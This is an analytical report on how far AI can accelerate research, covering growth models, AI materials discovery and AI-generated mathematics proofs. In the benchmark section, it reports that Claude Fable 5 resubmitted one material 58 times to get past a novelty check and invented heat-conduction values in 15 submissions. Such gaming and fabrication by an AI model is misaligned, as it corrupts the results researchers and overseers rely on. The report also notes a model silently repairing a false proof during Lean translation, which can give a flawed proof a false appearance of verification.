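A standard formula combines the two inputs:

R = [a × T^p + (1 − a) × E^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is research output, T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experiment, all measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight a is the percentage by which research output rises when thinking increases by 1% from today's level. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which means that if thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more thinking per experiment. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = T^a × E^(1 − a).

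An elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights describes a project that alternates between thinking and experiments and spends six months on each. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes six months and two days, so research goes almost twice as fast. Making thinking instant would save only two more days.

The table gives both inputs equal weight and leaves the amount of experiment unchanged.

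| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking | Years of technological progress in a decade, with 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 57 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 36 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 12 |

The last column accounts for diminishing returns using MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation. It assumes that research output jumps once and then grows 4% a year, as before. At an elasticity of 0.7, output jumps 3.7-fold, but technology at first grows only 2.7 times as fast, and its growth then slows. After many decades, technology is growing at its old rate again and is about 33 years ahead of where it would have been. In Ord's terms, this is an advancement rather than a lasting speed-up.

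MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is sensitive to the elasticity. Their figure of 10,000 times as much thinking, with physical inputs fixed, assumes an elasticity of 1. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.7, no amount of thinking could raise research effort more than about 17-fold, less than the 21.5-fold jump they need at the start. If the elasticity is below about 0.84, more thinking alone cannot produce the 620-fold rise they need by the end of the decade. They also expect AI to make experiments more useful, and at these elasticities their forecast would depend on that improvement.

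### Weak links in the whole economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019). According to Jones and Tonetti, who build on that paper, it emphasised that bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth. It also recognised that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

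Jones and Tonetti call the scarce, essential tasks "weak links". They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, so more of one is a poor replacement for another. If AI performed all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than a fifth, because the rest of the economy would be no more productive than before. Infinite productivity in software, which makes up about 2% of output, would add less than 1%.

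They explain past growth in the same way. Total factor productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Machines earned about 35% of income and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 points of growth a year, which implies that everything else together contributed roughly nothing.

Machines kept their share of income only by taking on new tasks. They did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and four fifths by 2023. If they had kept only their 1950 tasks, that work would have become so cheap that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero. An estimated 87% of the growth would also have been lost.

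That estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 it drops to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, more than all the growth that occurred. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true pace, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take on more tasks. They take the rate at which ideas get harder to find from Bloom and colleagues. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or eventually lose them all.

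In their extreme scenario, based on the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, but runaway growth still takes decades. The scenario starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the historical rate, so its dates are not forecasts.

Both scenarios are limited as guides to discovery because research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. The model therefore cannot represent AI transforming mathematics, for example, long before it transforms nursing.

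Other forecasters accept that bottlenecks matter but still expect much faster growth. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the supply of experiments will probably limit research on chips, robots and medicine. Yet it forecasts that AI will soon add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth, probably towards the lower end.

### Spending the savings on experiments

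Assuming a fixed number of experiments underestimates the speedup when money can buy more of them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can shift a fixed budget toward whatever is limiting its progress. If thinking used to take half the budget and becomes almost free, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and experiments, research then goes four times as fast, compared with twice as fast if the number of experiments stays fixed.

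More generally, suppose AI makes some research tasks infinitely productive. At the same elasticity, the speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of present spending that goes on the other tasks)²

About two thirds of research spending pays people, and the other third pays for equipment, buildings and materials. Jones calculates that research would go 4 times faster if AI took over a quarter of researchers' tasks, and 225 times faster if it took over 90%. Both figures assume that the equipment, buildings and materials also become infinitely productive. The same formula gives smaller speed-ups if AI can't improve half of what the non-labour spending buys, such as particle accelerators and chemicals.

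| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if everything else improves too | Speed-up if half the non-labour inputs do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | no limit | 36 |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in AI research between AI that does more with each unit of computing power and AI that leaves fewer tasks only people can do. Its model doesn't limit the computing power available for experiments, so it can't show how much slow experiments would matter.

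The best evidence for an elasticity of about 0.5 is a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which that was roughly the median estimate across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But they compared teams made up of different people, so they measured how well one researcher can replace another rather than how well thinking can replace experiments. A brilliant chemist may be a poor replacement for a missing biologist but still save the team many experiments.

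Jones also argues from experience that the elasticity is low. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not learn about the economy millions of times faster. This is good evidence that speeding up one research task is not enough to speed up research by a similar amount, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could take over most research tasks.

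Even a modest speed-up could matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with 2.6%. Over 150 years, the slower rate makes people about 15 times as rich and the faster one nearly 50 times. But sustaining the faster rate would take ever more research effort. Gains in some fields may also add little to overall growth because, as Jones points out, slow-moving industries hold back the whole economy. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation.

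### How AI could loosen the limit

People who expect a larger speed-up can accept a low elasticity and still reject the ceiling, because more thinking can help researchers learn more from each experiment. The formula can represent this with b × E in place of E, where b is the amount a researcher learns from each experiment. If b stays the same, 100 times as much thinking only doubles research output at an elasticity of 0.5. If the extra thinking also raises b tenfold, output rises about 18-fold.

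*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes how more thinking could speed up AI research even if experiments stay slow. Researchers could design tests more carefully, choose the most promising ones and try ideas on a small scale first. Similarly, a chemist might learn more from 20 well-chosen compounds than from 200 obvious ones.

How much AI can improve that choice depends on the problem. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists three conditions for AI to search well: too many options to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a way to simulate it. Searches for materials and drug candidates often meet these conditions, but choosing which disease mechanism to attack may not. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect the benefits to differ between biology, which is rich in data,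 and physics, where researchers have few anomalies to learn from. They think AI helps more with design than with finding new questions.

Simulation can replace an experiment with a calculation. This already works for many properties of crystals, because physicists know the relevant laws and can calculate approximate answers. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI can learn most skills only in simulation, since it may get better at the simulation without getting better at the real task. He also argues that some data do not exist until people make choices in a market. This second argument matters little for an alloy, whose strength doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The first still applies, because researchers must check a simulation against real samples, especially for materials unlike any it has been tested on.

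Robots and parallel laboratories increase the number of experiments, but they cannot make a chemical reaction finish sooner. If the number of experiments and the value of each one both grew tenfold, the total value of experiments would grow 100-fold. If thinking also grew 100-fold, research output would grow 100-fold at any elasticity of substitution between the two, because neither would become scarce relative to the other.

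The elasticity therefore matters most if experiments improve much more slowly than thinking. Amodei expects AI to find ways around slow experiments, while sceptics doubt it can do so quickly enough. There is no general estimate of how fast b rises as thinking becomes cheaper.

### Testing alloys and testing drugs against ageing

Suppose a team wants a stronger alloy. In each round, people take five days to interpret the last results and choose new samples, and the laboratory takes two days to make and test them. Twenty rounds take 140 days. If AI interprets the results and chooses the samples instantly, the same twenty rounds take 40 days. If it also chooses well enough to finish in five rounds, the search takes ten days, 14 times as fast as before.

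Some alloy tests are slow too. A turbine blade must resist gradual stretching at high temperatures, and tests for this can last thousands of hours. An AI could find a promising alloy in ten days, but testing whether it was safe to use could then take a year.

Testing a drug against ageing could take much longer. Suppose a trial takes six months to plan and analyse and ten years to run. Making the planning and analysis instant would shorten the project from 10.5 years to ten, or by about 5%. Choosing better drugs would raise the chance of success but not shorten the trial. Running 100 trials at once could bring several treatments instead of one, but the first would still take ten years.

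The largest gain would come from a faster way to tell whether a drug works. If a blood test after one year could predict who would stay healthy for the next ten, a project could take little more than a year. Researchers might be able to check the test without waiting ten years, by using stored samples from people whose later health they already know. AI could help find the patterns in those samples that predict later health.

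A blood test for ageing might predict health without predicting what a new drug does to it. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989, a large trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. Regulators would therefore have good reason to demand some long trials before they trusted the blood test.

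Benjamin Jones similarly thinks very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. A validated early test would move ageing research some way towards the faster group.

### Measuring the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other. They cite a review of many such studies, with an average estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper limits for their own elasticity, because firms in the studies could also respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

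They find further support in the share of income that goes to computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

Such estimates, particularly those from manufacturing, may not apply to thinking and experiments. A car factory needs four wheels for every car however well it plans, but a research team can often skip an experiment if someone works out the answer another way. The data also come from fairly small changes in wages and machine prices, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if thinking became a thousand times cheaper.

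Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in research itself by looking at how the balance between staff and computing power changed at four AI companies as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, far too high to imply a ceiling, when they used raw computing power as the second input. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead used the number of experiments the companies could run on models of the newest size. Those experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, because larger models needed more of it.

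They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, so neither number is reliable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on each kind of experiment.

The gap between 2.6 and zero came entirely from the definition of an experiment, so it also matters outside AI. A battery company would conclude that experiments are cheap and plentiful if it counted coin cells, but scarce if it counted full-size cells that had aged for years in a car.

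A randomised trial would be more convincing. Researchers could divide similar laboratories in one field into three groups, giving the first ten times its usual AI budget, the second ten times its usual capacity for experiments, and the third both. Outside experts would then judge how much each laboratory had discovered. If thinking and experiments have equal weight in producing discoveries, ten times the thinking should multiply output by about 1.8 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, 3.2 if it is 1 and 4.3 if it is 2. The trial would need many laboratories, since a few lucky discoveries could hide differences of that size.

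The trial would also need to last for years, because in the first months scientists would mostly use AI to do their old work faster, and the elasticity would look low. Over a longer period they could change their methods, build simulations and drop experiments they no longer needed. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, but results for AI research might not hold for alloys or medicine.

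## What AI has delivered in materials science

Materials research depends on both calculations, which AI can make much faster, and experiments, which remain slow, so it is a good test of the arguments about bottlenecks. According to *From prediction to realization*, a review of the field, AI has identified millions of apparently stable crystal structures, but chemists had made only several hundred of them when the predictions appeared.

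### How the methods work

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot release energy by rearranging into other compounds or pure elements. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy 100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below that of the pure elements. The atoms in a second compound, A₃B, could instead form pure A and AB, with half of the atoms in each, at an average of 50 meV below the pure elements. A₃B is therefore stable if its energy is 60 meV below the pure elements, but tends to break up if it is only 40 meV below. The lowest energies available at every composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and databases list a predicted crystal as stable if it lies on that boundary.

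Physics calculations of these energies usually use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. The faster machine-learning models learn from past DFT results.

A researcher who wants a material with a particular property can screen a long list of candidates or use a generative model to propose crystals intended to have that property. MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft Research, uses diffusion, as many image generators do. It learns to repair known crystals after a program has scrambled their atoms, and can then turn a random arrangement of atoms into a plausible crystal step by step. Further training on crystals of known stiffness or magnetism lets users aim for a chosen value of that property.

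Making a predicted crystal requires a recipe that specifies the starting powders and how to heat them. Software can suggest one by analogy with recipes in published papers. In a robotic laboratory, machines then mix and heat the powders and measure how the product scatters X-rays. The scattering pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software can compare it with the patterns of compounds that might have formed to identify the product. If the predicted crystal is missing, software uses the result to choose the next recipe.

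### GNoME and the hundreds of thousands of crystals

The largest claim came from Google DeepMind. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that the company's GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe how GNoME produced more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals, estimated their energies with neural networks and checked the most promising with density functional theory (DFT) calculations. It also searched from chemical formulas alone. The DFT results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, over 80% of the structures GNoME selected passed the DFT check, compared with under 6% at the start and 1% in earlier work.

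The 2.2 million and 381,000 figures differ because the new crystals were also compared with one another. All 2.2 million were more stable than the combinations of compounds already in the databases, but many were less stable than combinations that included other GNoME predictions, which left 381,000 on the updated hull. GNoME also displaced at least 5,000 older entries from the hull, and later predictions could displace some of GNoME's.

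Chemists had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, which is good evidence that many of its predictions are physically correct. Because the chemists made those compounds without GNoME, their work doesn't show that it sped anything up.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri looked for entries that were new, realistic and useful, and found little evidence of any that were all three. Some entries had simple problems. About 11% of the 384,870 entries contain one of six radioactive elements, including actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram. Unlike known fluorides, one predicted compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine contains free fluorine molecules.

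A more serious problem is disorder. Terbium and samarium atoms are so alike that they readily take each other's places in a crystal, yet GNoME often assigns each element its own sites. At furnace temperatures, random mixing lowers a crystal's free energy, which determines which form is stable. For equal amounts of two elements at 1,000°C, complete mixing lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per atom on the shared sites. An ordered arrangement is stable only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that. The DFT calculations behind GNoME describe crystals at absolute zero, where this effect vanishes, so they favour ordered crystals that would never form in a furnace. Once the elements mix, the supposedly new crystal is often a blend of known compounds.

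Cheetham and Seshadri found signs of this throughout the database. Separating similar elements makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about 34% of its entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1%. These figures are stronger evidence than individual examples because they cover every entry.

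They also drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a closely related structure for each. With so small a sample, this result would not be very surprising even if a quarter of the list had no known relative. A new composition can also be useful even if its structure is familiar. In earlier work, Cheetham and Seshadri had found that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, so a much longer list of compounds would be valuable if its entries were real.

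GNoME's list includes 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier search found. Any of them could lead to a battery electrolyte, but they were selected using calculations rather than experiments.

### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

The A-Lab at Berkeley tried to make predicted crystals without human help. It drew its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and checked them against a DeepMind database. The lab reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous work.

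*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) reports that 30% of 353 attempted recipes produced their target. Most of the successful targets came from recipes that the software had adapted from published papers. When those recipes failed, the A-Lab identified the compounds that had formed along the way and chose starting powders that would avoid the ones that had stalled the reaction. This method improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first attempts had not produced at all. For one calcium iron phosphate, the yield rose by about 70%.

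Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which elements mix across crystal sites that the predictions had assigned to one element each. X-rays can easily miss this mixing when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Before calling a material new, a chemist therefore has to rule out known compounds that fit the data as well as the predicted crystal does. Leeman and colleagues found the A-Lab's automated analysis too unreliable for this, though they praised its robots and its ability to choose reasonable recipes.

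Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) revised *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in *Author Correction*. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 compounds and judged four inconclusive. They removed another because it had been in the software's training data, which brought the result to 36 out of 57. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title now says "inorganic" instead of "novel".

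Part of the dispute remains after the correction, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success and their critics do not. By the looser definition, the A-Lab succeeded 63% of the time. That is an achievement in automation, since the robots had no earlier recipe for these targets, but there is no good evidence that they found a material unknown to chemists.

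The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, 11 of them because of slow reactions. Two more compounds formed when people reground some samples by hand and heated them further. Targets with a larger predicted margin of stability were not clearly more likely to succeed, so the predicted energy was little help in choosing among them.

### MatterGen's made-to-order crystal

MatterGen generates crystals that should have a property the user specifies. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* that its structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those from earlier generative models. For combinations of five elements, MatterGen found more thermodynamically stable crystals (those on the convex hull) with about 10,000 samples than a random search did with 600,000.

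MatterGen's stability results are calculated, and they use a generous definition of stable that includes crystals up to 100 meV per atom above the hull. The A-Lab accepted only those within 10 meV. Only 3% of MatterGen's structures fell below the hull of the largest set of known and predicted crystals used for comparison.

Zeni and colleagues tested their AI model in the laboratory by having it generate materials with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. Bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists squeezing from all sides, and steel's is about 160. They tried to make four candidates and obtained one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium whose measured value was within 20% of the target. This is a modest success for generating materials with a chosen property, but one sample cannot show how often the method works, and many other hard oxides might have come as close.

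The oxide was also not new, since chemists had first made it in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes a later reanalysis that identified the sample as a member of a known family of disordered compounds. Tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample, although MatterGen had placed them on separate sites. The *MatterGen* (2023) preprint had warned that disorder could make a known crystal look new. Before publication, the team added a check against 117,652 known disordered structures, but it did not exclude this oxide.

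*Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) describes a different kind of false novelty in crystals generated by MatterGen. One crystal that seemed original was a training example with a nickel atom missing, and another was two training examples stacked together. Others that matched nothing in the training data looked chemically reasonable, so MatterGen can do more than copy, but a count of unmatched structures overstates how many are original.

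### How many predictions survive the laboratory

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), a university group with no AI product to sell, carefully tested 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, a quick and cheap method, and examined the products with X-rays.

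Three of the 34 samples were new compounds with an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. A fourth, made of yttrium, cobalt and silicon, formed a previously unreported crystal structure, but not the predicted one. In ten samples, elements predicted to occupy separate sites were mixed on the same sites. Eleven samples separated into other compounds. Three more of the targets had already been reported in older papers that the databases had missed or mislabelled, which shows how hard it is even to establish that a compound is new.

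Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, with very mixed results.

| Test | Compounds attempted | New ordered compounds that matched the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group, one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 |
| Narayan's group, sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 |
| Prein's group, database targets | 16 | 1 at most |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues, database targets | 34 | 3 |
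| A-Lab, database targets | 57 | 0, by Leeman and colleagues' analysis |

Gautier's group worked through one family of compounds that chemists understood well and calculated the competing structures for each combination of elements, rather than using AI to search millions of candidates. Its success suggests that chemical knowledge in choosing targets matters more than the number of candidates. The comparison is rough because the groups used different elements and methods, and a compound that fails to form by arc melting might form by a slower route.

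Some of the failures look avoidable. Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing model that estimates, from a compound's formula, how likely its elements are to share sites, which is called disorder. The estimated chance was 20% or less for the three new compounds and above 50% for nine of the ten that turned out to be disordered. Excluding compounds with a high predicted chance of disorder would have saved a lot of work, though several with a low predicted chance failed in other ways.

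### The study that claimed 44% more discoveries

None of these tests shows whether AI makes a working research department more productive. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to answer this. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers, some of whom had an AI tool for finding materials. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Reed Smith's *Recent AI paper cites evidence that AI positively impacts scientific R&D* called the paper perhaps the first real-world evidence that AI improves research and development.

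In May 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper and asked for it to be withdrawn from public circulation (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). MIT also said the author was no longer at the institute. Privacy law prevented it from disclosing its review's findings. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, asked people not to rely on the paper's findings. MIT stepped in partly because the paper was already influencing public debate, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

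In January 2026, after the paper had been disowned, the trade publication R&D World again reported that researchers with AI make 44% more material discoveries. The article, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), names no underlying study and credits the figure to Cypris, a company that sells research software (Buntz, 2026, *How Cypris evolved from selling patent reports to agentic R&D intelligence*). The figure almost certainly comes from the disowned paper, perhaps at second hand, because the percentage is the same and the wording is very close.

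Losing this study leaves a larger gap in the evidence on the later stages of research than on the search for materials, where GNoME's gains are well documented. Its data on patents and product innovations were supposed to show that extra discoveries led to extra products. No comparable measurement exists to confirm or refute that link.

### Language models and the problem of recipes

Language-model agents can now run the computational search themselves. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests them on finding electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers need for stacking memory and processors. The seven tested models proposed over 500 materials that passed the computational checks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged the most per run with four, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 3.4.

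The agents also had to explain how to make each material. Specialists in thin films wrote the marking criteria, and a language model applied them. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough that a reviewer would try it. The markers judged that 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes were critically flawed, as were 96% of Claude Opus 5's and all of Kimi K3's.

Discovered Materials works on semiconductor materials and has a commercial interest in how people see this problem, so an outside group should repeat the test. The low score may also partly reflect what counted as a discovery. The listed criteria require that a crystal not collapse when its atoms vibrate, but not that it lie on or near the convex hull. Many crystals meet the first condition but not the second, and some of those may have no practical synthesis route, so even a good recipe writer would struggle with them.

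The search also had to be monitored for invalid submissions. In one early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time with a larger repeating unit, and the novelty check missed it. In another, it made up heat-conduction values in 15 submissions in a row. Automated counts of AI discoveries could include duplicates and invented results like these.

Specialised models may do better at synthesis. Berkeley Lab's *New AI Modeling Approach Accelerates the Development of Advanced Materials* describes a model, published in Nature Materials, that predicts in minutes which intermediate compounds, final products and impurities will form as a mixture of powders heats up. Older models relied mostly on which products had the lowest energy. The new one also estimates how fast atoms move through the disordered region where two grains meet.

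This is the right problem to work on, because many of the A-Lab's failures came from slow reactions. But Berkeley Lab has so far trained and tested the model only on oxides of barium and titanium, where its predictions agreed well with decades of published experiments. The next, harder test would be to have the model predict a recipe for a compound that nobody has made, preferably in another chemical family, and then try the recipe in a laboratory.

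### Robotic laboratories as a business

Several companies are now trying to turn the A-Lab's approach into a business. Radical AI, whose chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, also helped lead the A-Lab, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. Its robots make every sample, but people still help test strength and interpret the results. Its chief executive, Joseph Krause, told Rock-Torcivia that processing and manufacturing are always the biggest bottleneck in materials science. Radical AI has not reached that stage. Krause hopes eventually to connect discovery with manufacturability tests in a couple of weeks, a process that now takes 10 to 15 years.

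Other companies' results are also difficult to judge from their announcements. In IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026), the British firm CuspAI says it screened 300 trillion possible molecules for the chemical company Kemira and found twenty promising materials in six months, work that would normally take years. *CuspAI Launches 'AI Materials Foundry' a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, a longer announcement in North American Clean Energy, calls the candidates validated but says they will undergo further testing and validation. The six months therefore cover the search but not the development of finished products.

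In November 2025, the Trump administration announced the Genesis Mission, which aims to connect national laboratories' supercomputers, instruments, data and AI systems in one platform. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes how SLAC, one of those laboratories, is contributing data storage and fast X-ray experiments.

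Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. If research productivity would otherwise keep falling by 5% a year, as it has across the American economy, it would be about 40% lower after a decade. To reach the goal, AI and the other reforms would have to make research more than three times as productive as it would have been without them. A shared platform could help with data and computing, but much less with slow experiments and manufacturing.

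Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) reports a system of AI agents that speeds up calculation. The system runs complex simulations from start to finish so that more scientists can use them. In experiments, Argonne's robotic laboratory, Polybot, screened 90,000 combinations of materials in weeks instead of months.

### Which steps have become faster

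| Step | Best available figure | Why it may overstate the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding crystals that calculations call stable | About 80 times as many successes per DFT check as in earlier work | Many would be disordered or already known |
| Proposing crystals in a chosen chemical system | More found by MatterGen than by a random search with nearly 60 times as many samples | For simpler systems, swapping elements did as well or better |
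| Writing a recipe | Minutes to simulate a reaction with Berkeley Lab's model | It covers one family of oxides |
| Making and measuring samples | About 21 recipes a day at the A-Lab, over 25 alloys a day at Radical AI | No matched comparison with human chemists, and people still check the results |
| Scale-up, qualification and manufacture | No measured speed-up | |

The first gain is by far the largest and best documented, but much of it is lost when chemists try to make the predicted compounds. At the success rate that Di Gianluca and colleagues found, a chemist would have to try about eleven database predictions to get one new ordered compound, which might have no use. Better filters for disorder could soon improve this rate. Better synthesis recipes would also help, but language models have so far been poor at writing them.

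No crystal that AI first proposed appears to be in wide commercial use as of late 2026. Companies may well sell alloys or coatings that AI helped to adjust, and they have little reason to announce it, but those would be improved versions of known materials. This is weak evidence about AI's eventual value, because GNoME's predictions are only three years old and new materials usually take much longer to reach wide use. If AI is shortening that period, the first sign should be a predicted material that passes a customer's tests well ahead of the usual schedule.

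## What AI has delivered in other sciences and in science as a whole

AI's most striking recent results have come in mathematics, where checking is fastest. Software can check a formal proof in about a day, while a chemist may need weeks to make a predicted crystal and a drug company needs years to learn whether a molecule helps patients. Fast checking helps because a model can make thousands of wrong attempts and still succeed if something reliable rejects them. Wrong answers accumulate when checking is slow, as they did among the predicted crystals.

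### Proofs that software can check

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a complete proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a computer can verify every logical step. At least one of the results was less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American.

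A much bigger claim followed in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a flow can break down this way if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

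Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They had also expected this to be the next of the Clay Institute's seven problems to be solved. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach, Scientific American reported, and a rival pair, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had just solved a related problem. The AI may therefore have saved much less time than the problem's 90-year history suggests.

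A correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write that proof in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

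Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves less. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't threaten the theorem, but mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on the Lean check.

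OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and was less thoroughly checked. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error ruined an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others and said it had released about half of the results without full verification. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

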